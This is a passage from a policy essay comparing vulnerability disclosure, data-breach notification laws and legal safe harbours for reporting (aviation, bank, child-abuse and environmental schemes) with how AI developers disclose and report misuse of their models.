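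Once there were so many entries, a high count no longer looked like proof of a bad product. When the maintainers of the Linux kernel began issuing their own vulnerability numbers in 2024, they took a broad view of what might be a security flaw and published thousands of entries. Few people concluded that Linux had become less safe. Willis had defended the early notices on similar grounds, writing that the existence of vulnerabilities is "neither surprising nor alarming". AI developers have not reached this stage with misuse, partly because few of them publish regularly.

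The third change was legal protection for researchers who find flaws. Since 2016, an exemption from US copyright law has let researchers break digital locks on many products to test their security. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. France went further in 2016 with a safe harbour in its Law for a Digital Republic, but the safe harbour covers only people who report the flaw exclusively to the national cybersecurity agency, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. Researchers who rely on it therefore give up the threat to publish.

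None of these protections shields a vendor from lawsuits by its customers. Vendors rarely needed that protection, because software licences usually exclude most liability for defects and courts have mostly enforced those terms. Admitting flaws became routine in an industry where doing so seldom led to a large lawsuit.

### Europe's duty to report exploited flaws

The EU has now made part of this practice compulsory. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. Under the definition quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), a flaw is being actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission.

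According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix is available. It files all three through a single website run by ENISA. Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reported that the site was live by 14 September.

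The manufacturer's report is confidential, so Brombach's description of it as public is misleading. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the manufacturer sends the report to ENISA and to the national incident response team where the manufacturer is based. That team passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, though it may delay doing so in exceptional cases. The manufacturer must separately tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves.

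The Act changes the incentives in two ways. A manufacturer that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. And under Article 17, the "mere act of notification" does not increase the manufacturer's liability (European Union, 2024), though a customer can still sue over the flaw itself.

The deadlines start only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation, so a company that does not monitor attacks has less to report. Security companies and victims limit this problem because they often notice attacks first and can tell the manufacturer, which starts the 24-hour deadline. Under Article 15, they can also notify the authorities themselves.

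The Act is unlikely to cover much AI misuse. If hackers use Claude to find and exploit an unknown flaw in a company's file-sharing software, the maker of that software has to report it. Anthropic generally doesn't, because nobody exploited a flaw in Claude. The Act is also unlikely to cover a scammer who uses his own account to ask a chatbot for persuasive messages, because he isn't breaking into anything.

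### Why AI misuse lacks the same pressure

An outside researcher can examine a copy of macOS, find a flaw and prove publicly that it exists. The equivalent evidence of an AI model's misuse is a private conversation on the developer's servers. Jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards, fall somewhere between the two.

| | Software flaw | Jailbreak | Misuse by a user |
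|---|---|---|---|
| Who can find it? | Vendor, researchers, attackers | Developer, researchers, users | Usually the developer; sometimes a victim, the police or another company |
| Who can publish proof? | Any finder | Any finder | Usually only the developer |
| What ends the case? | A patch that users install | A new filter or further training, often only for a time | Often nothing; a banned user can return |

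If nobody outside the company discovers the misuse, nobody can set a deadline for disclosing it. If an outsider had discovered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's misuse in June 2025 and given OpenAI a 90-day deadline, the company's decision about the attacker would have become public months before the attack.

In a few cases, outsiders have found AI misuse much as researchers find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic, for example, learned of some propaganda operations from other organisations. An organisation that passes on such a lead could set a deadline, promising to publish what it knows after 90 days whatever the developer does. This would work best for propaganda and scams, which leave public traces. It would do little to expose a person who plans an attack alone with a chatbot, and a public deadline could be dangerous if the police were still investigating.

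Misuse of an AI model has no final fix comparable to a software patch. In software, the vendor and the finder both want to wait for the patch, and once users have installed it, the details help criminals much less. Banning a misuser doesn't offer the same protection, since the misuser may soon return. If the method still works, a detailed report may teach it to others, and waiting 90 days may not help. Developers can reasonably describe some techniques only vaguely for this reason, but it doesn't justify withholding the number of cases, the kind of harm or how long detection took.

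Hosted software is a closer comparison for AI than software people install. When a company finds a flaw in its own cloud service, it can fix the flaw without its customers doing anything or even knowing. Vendors issued few CVE numbers for such flaws, and Microsoft began issuing them for critical flaws in its cloud services only in 2024, about 25 years after the CVE list started. So even in an industry used to admitting mistakes, disclosure came late where customers could not see the problem and had no patch to install. This is probably the best software precedent for how AI developers will behave if nobody puts pressure on them.

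AI developers also have less reason than software vendors to expect a licence agreement to protect them, because the victim of misuse is often someone who never signed one.

### Do the new AI flaw-reporting systems cover misuse?

Several researchers have tried to adapt software vulnerability disclosure to AI. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes at AI developers with legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone affected. The shared system would address the common problem of one jailbreak working on several companies' models.

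Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built a version of that system (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A person who finds a problem fills in one form, with questions that depend on the kind of problem. The system produces a report in a standard format that software can read. The reporter can keep it private or send it to several developers, incident databases and coordination centres at once.

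They also compared 12 existing reporting systems. Nine allow some form of public disclosure, eight share reports with other organisations, and three accept anonymous reports. The four run by AI developers are narrower in scope. Anthropic's, Google's and one of OpenAI's accept vulnerability reports. OpenAI's other system is a form for reporting harmful content. It was the only one of the four classed as covering safety incidents, and the only one that allows neither public disclosure nor sharing with other organisations.

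FLARE-AI covers some misuse. It defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of a safety or security policy, with or without malicious intent. It also accepts reports of incidents, which are real events that caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. Someone who discovered that a match on a dating app was really Claude could report it, and so could a researcher who traced a propaganda network to a particular model.

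But people can report only the misuse they know about, and the developer is usually the first to know. FLARE-AI carries reports from outsiders to developers and other organisations. It does not require developers to report their own cases, and the 2025 proposals also mainly help outside researchers. Both could increase pressure to fix the weaknesses that misusers exploit, since a researcher who reports a jailbreak can publish it if the developer does nothing. But the developer can still decide whether to tell anyone about the people who used that jailbreak before the researcher found it.

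## What did data-breach notification laws do to companies' incentives?

A company that loses personal data is often in the same position as an AI developer that catches someone misusing its model, because the criminal may be the only outsider who knows. Since 2003, lawmakers have responded by requiring companies to tell the victims. These laws exposed breaches that companies could otherwise have hidden, and they probably reduced identity theft a little. They also gave companies reasons to put less in writing and to keep their notices vague.

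### From California to the SEC

California's law was the first and took effect in July 2003. A company that loses unencrypted personal data, such as a name and social security number, must tell the affected Californians, whether or not anyone has used the data. If the company had encrypted the data and kept the key safe, it does not have to notify them. The law therefore gives companies a reason to encrypt data as well as requiring disclosure.

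Few people noticed California's notification law until early 2005, when ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal records, told about 35,000 Californians that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had obtained their data. The criminals also had the records of more than 100,000 people in other states, but no law required ChoicePoint to notify them, and it did so only after those states' attorneys general protested. Other states then passed their own notification laws, and by 2018 all 50 had one.

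These laws differ in ways that affect incentives. Some let a company skip the notice if it decides harm is unlikely, and some require a report to a regulator as well. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes research by the legal scholar Aniket Kesari, who argues that treating all the laws as one policy hides which versions work.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives a company 72 hours to tell the national data protection authority about a breach. The company must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only of high-risk breaches.

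The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2023) added a rule to protect investors. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important (JD Supra, *Recent Developments Relating to the SEC’s Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements*).

| | California | GDPR | SEC rule |
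|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone acquires unencrypted personal data of listed kinds | Any personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | A cybersecurity incident the company judges material |
| Deadline | Originally "without unreasonable delay"; 30 days since January 2026 | 72 hours after becoming aware | Four business days after the judgement |
| Recipient | The people concerned; also the attorney general if there are more than 500 | The data protection authority; also the people concerned if the risk is high | Investors, through a public filing |
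| Penalty | Lawsuits by injured customers and the state | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | SEC enforcement |

Suppose a company covered by the European, Californian and SEC rules discovers on 2 March 2026 that hackers have copied its customer database. It has until 5 March to tell the European authority and until 1 April to write to Californians. If its managers conclude on Friday 13 March that the theft is material, they must tell investors by Thursday 19 March. Only the SEC's deadline depends on when managers decide the theft is material, although the rule forbids them to delay that decision unreasonably.

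### Did the laws reduce identity theft?

Schneier gives the economic argument for notification laws in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. A company that loses people's data normally leaves those people to deal with the consequences. If it has to announce the loss, it suffers some of them itself and has more reason to prevent another.

The best-known test is Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* Because states passed their laws in different years, they could compare the change in identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in states that had just passed a law with the change in similar states without one, and attribute the difference to the law. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Since breaches caused at most 35% of the identity theft whose origin was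 known, the fall in all identity theft may have been only about 2%.

The true effect could be larger than estimated. A national company that has to notify Californians will often notify everybody and improve its security everywhere, so comparing states leaves out the benefit to people in states without a law. People who receive a notice also check their bank statements more carefully and may report thefts they would have overlooked, so reported thefts may fall less than actual thefts. On the other hand, states that passed laws early may have been doing other things to fight fraud, in which case the estimate could be too high.

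The result also does not show who prevented the thefts. Companies may have protected data better, or people who received a notice may have frozen their credit before a thief could use it. Only the first would be evidence that disclosure changes a company's behaviour. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), a later study of the same laws, describes their effectiveness as "far from settled".

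Research on share prices also suggests a modest penalty. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006), in *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, ran an event study of 79 breaches and found that a company's shares fell by about 0.6% relative to the market when the news came out. The loss grew over the next day or so, then shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. Tosun, in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, also found a short-lived reaction to companies' first hacks, but detected changes in the companies' policies for up to five years afterwards. Managers may therefore take a breach more seriously than investors do, perhaps because they have to deal with regulators, lawsuits and customers.

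### What does it cost to hide an attack?

*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared cyberattacks that listed firms disclosed with attacks that firms withheld but outsiders later revealed. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders revealed a withheld attack, but by only 0.7% after a voluntary disclosure.

The gap of 2.9 percentage points may reflect investors' anger at the secrecy, their reaction to worse attacks, or both, and the study cannot separate the two. Firms choose which attacks to withhold, and the researchers' own explanation is that they withhold the worst ones. If a withheld attack would have cost the firm 3% even with prompt disclosure, concealment added only 0.6 points, and if it would have cost 3.6%, concealment added nothing.

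The 0.7% figure may also be too low. Amir and colleagues estimate that managers tend to disclose once investors already think there is about a 40% chance of an attack. The share price should have absorbed about 40% of the loss by then, so a further fall of 0.7% would imply a total of nearly 1.2%. The estimate of the larger figure has also changed, from about 2.6% in an earlier version, Amir and Levi's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber Attacks?*

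The data omit a third group of attacks, those that firms withheld and nobody ever revealed. These cost the firm little, so the average cost of staying silent is lower than 3.6%, and how much lower depends on the chance of discovery. Taking the published figures at face value, a manager who expects to lose 0.7% by disclosing and 3.6% if caught loses less on average by staying silent whenever the chance of getting caught is below 19%. If disclosing a severe attack would cost 3%, that threshold rises to 83%, so managers have the most reason to hide the attacks that investors most need to hear about.

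Applied to AI misuse, the study is good evidence that voluntary disclosures make the problem look less serious than companies know it to be, but much weaker evidence that a developer would lose more by hiding a case than by publishing it.

Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) also report that managers were less likely to trade their company's shares before disclosing an attack when state law clearly required them to report it, and more likely to trade on withheld information when the reporting threshold left more to their discretion. In 2017, for example, an executive at the credit bureau Equifax worked out that the company had suffered a huge breach, sold his shares before the public heard about it, and later went to prison for insider trading. Anthropic's employees now hold shares in a listed company too, and there is no clear rule for when a serious misuse case must be made public.

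### Lawsuits and missing paperwork

A breach notice gives a plaintiff's lawyer a date, a description of the stolen data and a list of potential clients who all received the same letter. Lawyers watch the public breach registers that some attorneys general keep, and often file class actions within days of a large breach. Since 2020, Californians whose unencrypted data a thief obtains through a company's poor security have been able to claim roughly $100 to $800 each without proving any loss. If a breach affects a million of them, the minimum total is about $100 million.

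A breach notice does not create the harm that people sue over, and a company can reduce its legal risk after sending one. In a 2014 study of federal breach lawsuits, Romanosky, David Hoffman and Acquisti found that the odds of a suit were 3.5 times higher when people had lost money, and about six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring. In 2021 the Supreme Court made it harder for people who have suffered no concrete harm to sue for damages in federal court. A company that expects a lawsuit will still try to limit what the other side can find in its files.

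Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed lawyers, security specialists and insurers for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* and found that lawyers now often run the response to a breach. Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential legal advice out of court, and a related rule protects documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. So the lawyer hires the investigators, controls who sees their findings and sometimes asks them not to write a report. According to FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, some lawyers told the researchers that even before any breach, they tried to prevent risk assessments that highlighted glaring weaknesses, for instance with red labels.

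These precautions often fail. Baker McKenzie's *Protecting Privilege Over Forensic Incident Reports in Data Breach Cases* (2021) describes a ruling against a hacked company that wanted to keep an investigator's report secret. The court found that the company would have needed such a report for ordinary business reasons even without a lawsuit. It took the company's sharing of the report with its own IT staff and the FBI as a sign that the report's purpose was not just legal. After that decision, a lawyer might advise a client to share less with the people who could fix the problem or catch the hackers. The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* calls keeping these reports privileged a "frequently losing" battle, which helps explain why lawyers prefer to have no written report.

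AI developers have the same reason to limit their records of misuse, but they also need those records to recognise a banned user who returns under another name and to work out which safeguards failed. If lawyers persuade investigators to discuss their worst cases only by telephone, the developer will have less to publish and will be worse at stopping misuse.

### Why are so many notices vague?

Breach laws can force a company to send a notice, but they have been less successful at making the notice informative. In many early filings under the SEC's rule, companies had not yet decided whether the incident was material. Some mentioned an effect on operations, but none discussed qualitative effects such as damage to reputation, according to JD Supra's *2024 SEC Cybersecurity Rule Updates*.

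In May 2024 the SEC's staff asked companies to use Item 1.05, the section the rule added to the form, only for incidents they had judged material, and to make voluntary disclosures in another section. Gerding (2024), who led the division responsible, warned that a company that files voluntarily still has to decide whether the incident is material. Valdetero and van Wengen (2025), in *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*, counted 41 companies that had disclosed incidents on the form since April 2024, 26 in the voluntary section and 15 in the mandatory one. They also found more detail in recent filings. Other companies have mentioned incidents only in their quarterly or annual reports, according to NYU's *An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting*.

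Companies may have made the 26 voluntary filings because they expected the news to leak, rather than because they like to be open. Filing voluntarily let them announce the incident in their own words without conceding that it mattered to investors. The mandatory rule probably encourages this, since a company that discloses an incident early is harder to accuse of hiding it if it later turns out to be serious.

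Trade associations want the SEC to loosen its requirements. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asks that any changes also apply to foreign companies listed in the United States. According to freewritings.law's summary, the associations object that the four-day deadline forces companies to publicise ongoing attacks, and that the annual descriptions of security processes have become similar boilerplate that tells investors little. The associations have a point about the boilerplate.

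Criminals have also used the rule. In November 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had not disclosed the gang's attack on it. The rule had not yet taken effect, but extortionists had another way to pressure victims, by threatening to report them to their regulator. A hacker who stole data with an AI model's help could similarly threaten to tell the press which developer had failed to notice.

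### Companies that detect less have less to report

A company that keeps poor logs may never learn that someone copied its data, or may be unable to tell whose data it was, so it may send fewer breach notices than a careful competitor. AI misuse reports have the same weakness.

Two things reduce the problem for breaches. Outsiders often discover the theft, because stolen data turns up for sale, a bank traces a series of frauds to one shop, or the hackers demand a ransom. Regulators can also punish the weak security itself. In 2020 the British data protection authority fined the hotel group Marriott £18.4 million over an attack on a chain it had bought in 2016. Hackers had been in the chain's systems unnoticed from 2014 to 2018. Marriott's ignorance did not excuse it, because the GDPR requires companies to protect personal data as well as to report its loss.

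American AI statutes mostly have the reporting part of this arrangement, but set no general standard for how well a developer must look for criminals among its users.

### What did the Sullivan and SolarWinds cases signal?

Two American cases made security chiefs worry about their personal liability. In the first, a man was punished for concealing a breach from investigators. The second, which mostly failed, was about the difference between what a company wrote internally about its security and what it told the public.

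Joseph Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, while the FTC was investigating a 2014 breach at the company. According to Judge Margaret McKeown's opinion, printed in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), hackers got in by much the same route in October 2016 and downloaded the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people. The stolen files also held the personal details of 57 million customers and drivers. Sullivan had recently testified to the FTC about Uber's encryption, and his team knew that news of the breach would look bad given what the company had told the agency.

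Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme. In return, they promised to delete the data and signed an agreement that described their attack as research. Sullivan then approved statements to the FTC that the breach had proved wrong. He also falsely told Dara Khosrowshahi, who became chief executive in 2017, that the hackers had not downloaded any data. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public. The FTC replaced a settlement it had already accepted with one that imposed additional reporting duties.

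A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of concealing somebody else's felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation (Dissent, *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*, 2025). He argued on appeal that the government had never before prosecuted an individual for how a company handled a cybersecurity incident (MLex, *Former Uber security officer asks US appeals court to revisit conviction*, 2025). The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction, and on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the case (*Order List*, 2026).

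Sullivan's conviction does not make it a crime in general to stay silent about an incident. Sullivan knew about an open federal investigation, and Uber conceded that it had a duty to give the FTC this information. The appeals court avoided deciding whether a person with no such duty could obstruct an investigation just by withholding information. An AI developer that bans a hacker and tells nobody has done much less than Sullivan did. Knowing that a user has committed a felony and staying silent is not enough for misprision, because courts require an active step to conceal the crime, such as destroying records or misleading the police. The case should worry executives mainly if a federal agency is already asking about misuse and they let the company give it incomplete answers.

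SolarWinds makes network management software. In an attack that became public in December 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates to break into government agencies and large companies. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. According to *SEC Enforcement* (2025), the agency argued that the company had presented security problems as hypothetical risks and had misdescribed its security practices. Much of the evidence came from internal messages and presentations in which staff had been frank about weaknesses.

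In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds but let a narrow fraud claim proceed, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). That claim concerned a statement on the company's website about how good its security was. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case for good. The SEC's announcement, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), cites only the agency's discretion and says the decision does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case.

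Security chiefs had feared that the SEC's case against SolarWinds would lead to honest risk assessments being used against the people who wrote them, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. The dismissal reduces that fear but does not remove it, because private plaintiffs can still use such assessments. In October 2024, four technology companies that were SolarWinds customers and had been attacked by the same hackers each paid between $990,000 and $4 million to settle SEC charges that they had played down the attacks.

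In the SolarWinds case, the judge dismissed the claims about what the company disclosed after the attack, when it was still working out what had happened, but allowed the claim about its earlier promise of good security to proceed. An AI developer that publishes an honest but incomplete misuse report soon after finding a case is probably in a better position than one that advertises strong safeguards its own investigators doubt.

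### How well does the comparison with AI misuse hold?

A breach law can define its trigger precisely as someone obtaining certain kinds of data without permission, and the company can usually search its database for the people it has to tell. Lawmakers would find it much harder to define a reportable case of AI misuse. A user may ask for help with a scam and be refused, or get help and never send the message. A novelist's requests may also resemble those of someone planning a murder.

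OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account over violent content, but it says its reviewers found no credible and imminent planning. A law that required developers to report every ban for violent content would have covered her, but one that required a report only when reviewers found a credible threat would not have, if OpenAI's description is right. A credible-threat rule resembles the SEC's, because the company's own judgement triggers the duty to report. Experience with breaches favours a trigger that depends on a recorded event, such as a ban. But a developer could respond by banning fewer people or recording vaguer reasons, so somebody would have to audit the bans.

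Data breaches and AI misuse also differ in who is harmed. A shop that loses card numbers can lose the affected customers' business, whereas the victims of AI misuse are often not the developer's customers. Equifax is a closer comparison, because most of the 147 million people whose data it lost in 2017 had never bought anything from it and could not easily leave. Its chief executive still resigned within weeks, and the company later agreed to pay up to $700 million. Regulators and courts applied the pressure that customers could not. They were able to do so partly because Equifax knew whose records it had lost, whereas no such list exists for the targets of a propaganda campaign.

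Breach law transfers better to hacking than to other kinds of misuse. Under the GDPR, a company that processes data for a client must tell the client about a breach without undue delay, and the client then deals with the authority and the public. A similar duty could require an AI developer to warn an organisation as soon as the developer sees a user breaking into the organisation's systems. The warning would start the organisation's own notification deadlines, its customers would hear about the theft from a company they know, and the developer would not have to name anybody in public. This would not work for a planned attack on a former partner, where the police are a better recipient, or for surveillance by a government, where a careless warning could put a dissident in danger.

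The GDPR also lets a company report a breach before it knows everything and add the rest in stages. Developers could do the same with misuse, giving an authority the basic facts within days and publishing a fuller account after the investigation. Anthropic took eight months or more to publish some of its September 2026 cases, which may be reasonable for a public report but would be far too long for a victim who needs to change passwords.

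Public registers of data breaches are also worth copying. A register of AI misuse could list each developer's bans and referrals by type of harm, without describing any user, along with figures on how much effort the developer put into finding misuse.

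## Do organisations report more when the law protects them?

Organisations usually report more when the law protects them, but people can learn little from the extra reports. Four older American schemes show both effects. AI developers have much less protection. As of early December 2026, US law protects some private warnings about hacking but gives very little protection to published misuse reports.

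### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a hill, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had nearly hit the same hill about six weeks earlier, but that airline warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System the next year so that such warnings would reach everybody. Pilots did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports.

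A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule has ten days to report it to NASA. NASA sends the pilot a receipt and removes names and other identifying details before it puts the report in a public database. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for a pilot with a receipt. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the past five years.

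NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and has recently received around 100,000 a year. Immunity explains only part of this growth, because there are more flights and airlines now forward reports from their own safety programmes. Denmark provides a cleaner comparison. In 2001 a Danish law promised air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment, and their reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg (2003) of the Danish air traffic service. The law also made reporting compulsory, so immunity does not explain the whole increase, but controllers would probably not have reported mistakes that nobody else had noticed if they had only been required to.

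The American system's main weakness is that nobody has to act on a report. Pilots had used it for years to report close calls with helicopters near Washington's Reagan National Airport. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided there, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times since October 2021.

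Anonymity would be harder to arrange for AI developers than for pilots. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, but only a handful of companies run the most capable chatbots, so a reader could often guess which one a report described.

### Banks that report too much

American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that a customer is laundering money or committing certain other crimes. Since 1992 the law has protected them from lawsuits over these reports, and most courts apply the protection even if the suspicion was wrong. The reports go to the Treasury's financial crimes unit, which makes them available to police. Banks may not tell the customer about a report. They must also monitor transactions, and regulators punish those that do it badly. In 2024 TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion, largely over transactions it had failed to monitor.

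Banks filed roughly 60,000 reports in 1996. By 2023, banks and other financial businesses were filing about 4.6 million a year. The economist Előd Takáts (2011) explained in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* how such growth can make enforcement worse. In his model, a bank knows how suspicious each transaction looks, but the government sees only whether the bank reported it. The government can fine the bank for failing to report a transaction that later turns out to be criminal. As the fine rises, the bank also reports less suspicious transactions, until investigators learn almost nothing from a report.

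Suppose investigators can look into 1,000 reports a year and cannot tell which are the strongest. If banks report only their 2,000 most suspicious transactions, and 30% of these are criminal, the investigators find about 300 crimes. If higher fines push the banks to report 20,000 transactions, of which 5% are criminal, the banks report 1,000 crimes instead of 600, but the investigators find only about 50. Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks have a reason to leave out the weak ones.

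Immunity contributes to the problem by removing a bank's main legal reason to hesitate before naming an innocent customer. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of the banks' reports. The reports are more useful than this figure suggests, because investigators also search the database without contacting the bank.

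Organisations can also file reports instead of taking other action. The FinCEN Files, a collection of leaked reports that BuzzFeed News and other outlets published in 2020, showed that large banks kept moving money for customers they had repeatedly reported. An AI developer with similar immunity might report a scammer to the police but leave the scammer's account open.

### Why a large total of child abuse reports is hard to interpret

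AI developers already have a duty to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). A company that reports is immune from lawsuits and state or federal charges over the report unless it acted with malice or recklessness. The law does not require companies to search for the material, partly for constitutional reasons. If the government forced them to search, courts might treat them as its agents, and defendants could ask to exclude evidence found without a warrant. A law that required developers to search chats for other crimes could raise the same problem.

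NCMEC publishes the number of reports it receives from each company every year. For 2023, Facebook's total was about 17.8 million and Apple's was 267. Apple's services are unlikely to have had so little child sexual abuse material. Apple had dropped a plan to scan photos in its cloud storage, and victims later sued it for failing to look. Publishing the totals can embarrass a company that does not search, but only if readers realise that this may be why its total is low.

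The total number of reports from all companies peaked at 36.2 million in 2023 and fell to 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the fall came from a change that let companies combine duplicate reports about the same viral image or video.

OpenAI sent 75,027 child exploitation reports in the first half of 2025, about 79 times the 947 it sent in the first half of 2024, according to Wired's *OpenAI's Child Exploitation Reports Increased Sharply This Year* (2025). The amount of content reported rose only about 23-fold, from 3,252 pieces to 74,559. ChatGPT also had roughly four times as many weekly users as a year before, so the content reported per user rose nearly sixfold. OpenAI attributed the increase in reports to extra capacity for reviewing them, new features that accept images, and more users. The published totals do not show how much of the increase came from more reviewing and how much from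 more abuse.

NCMEC received more than a million reports connected with AI in 2025, up from about 67,000 in 2024, and the vast majority came from Amazon, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Found 'High Volume' of Child Sex Abuse Material in AI Training Data* (2026). Amazon made them after scanning material from outside sources before training its models on it. The reports had little to do with Amazon's users, so the total is a very poor measure of how much people misuse AI. Amazon told Bloomberg that it deliberately set its scans to catch too much, which produced many false positives. It could not say where the material came from, and NCMEC said this left investigators unable to act on the reports. The scanning was still worthwhile because it kept the material out of Amazon's models.

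Low-quality reports are a problem across the CyberTipline. Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed 66 people at companies, NCMEC and police forces for a Stanford study. They found that police often could not tell which reports would lead them to a child in danger, partly because many companies left out useful details. A thin report fulfils a company's legal duty almost as well as a good one.

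### Polluters confess more when inspectors are nearby

Since the mid-1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that report their own violations. The company must normally report a violation within 21 days of discovering it and correct it within 60, and must still give up any money it saved by breaking the law. The EPA cancels the punitive part of the fine if the company found the violation through a regular audit or a similar system, and 75% of that part if it found the violation by chance. This rewards companies for looking for violations as well as for reporting them, which an ordinary safe harbour for reports would not do. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

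Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) studied which facilities used this policy in *Coerced Confessions*. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. They were also more likely to report in states that gave immunity for self-reported violations. Inspectors tend to visit places with more problems to report, which may explain part of the first result. Still, that result fits the theory that a reduced penalty attracts only companies that fear getting caught.

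AI developers rarely face anything like an inspection for misuse. If Short and Toffel's result carries over, a safe harbour for developers would work much better alongside an auditor who might find unreported cases.

The number of companies using the policy has grown, especially since the EPA opened an online reporting system in 2015. In 2018, companies reported violations at more than 1,500 facilities, 47% more than the year before. However, *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies reported were typically minor compared with those the EPA found itself, and many were failures to file paperwork. Companies seem to have reported violations when doing so had few consequences. AI developers may similarly choose to disclose misuse cases that nobody will sue over.

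| Scheme | Protection | Who sees the report | Trend in volume | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | No fine or suspension for accidental violations | NASA; the public sees an anonymised version | About 400 a month at first; around 100,000 a year recently | Nobody has to act on a warning |
| Suspicious activity reports | Immunity from lawsuits over the report | Treasury and law enforcement; secret from the customer | About 60,000 in 1996; 4.6 million in 2023 | Weak reports bury strong ones |
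| CyberTipline | Immunity unless malicious or reckless | NCMEC and police; the public sees company totals | 36.2 million in 2023; 20.5 million in 2024 after a counting change | No duty to search; many thin reports |
| EPA self-reporting | Punitive fine cut by 75% or 100% | The EPA; the public can usually request it | More than 1,500 facilities in 2018, up 47% in a year | Companies mostly confess minor violations |

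None of these schemes protects an organisation from a victim's lawsuit after publishing a detailed account under its own name. Their success therefore supports protecting referrals and other private reports more than it supports protecting public ones.

### The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest thing AI developers have to such a scheme. It protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", meaning information needed to describe or identify a hacking threat or a security weakness. Under *Protection from liability* (U.S. Code, 2024), courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit over sharing or receiving an indicator in line with the Act.

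The protection covers warnings to other companies as well as to the government, according to DHS and DOJ's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024). The company must share for a cybersecurity purpose and first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Competitors who share in this way also get an antitrust exemption. Sharing information with the federal government does not waive legal privilege. The information is also exempt from public records requests, and regulators generally cannot use it against the company that shared it.

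Suppose Anthropic finds hackers using Claude to break into an airline. If it sends the airline the internet addresses the hackers are using, the Act should protect it from a lawsuit over that warning. It can also send the addresses to the Department of Homeland Security through the approved channel. But the Act does not help if the airline sues Anthropic for letting the hackers use Claude, because that lawsuit is about the misuse, not the sharing.

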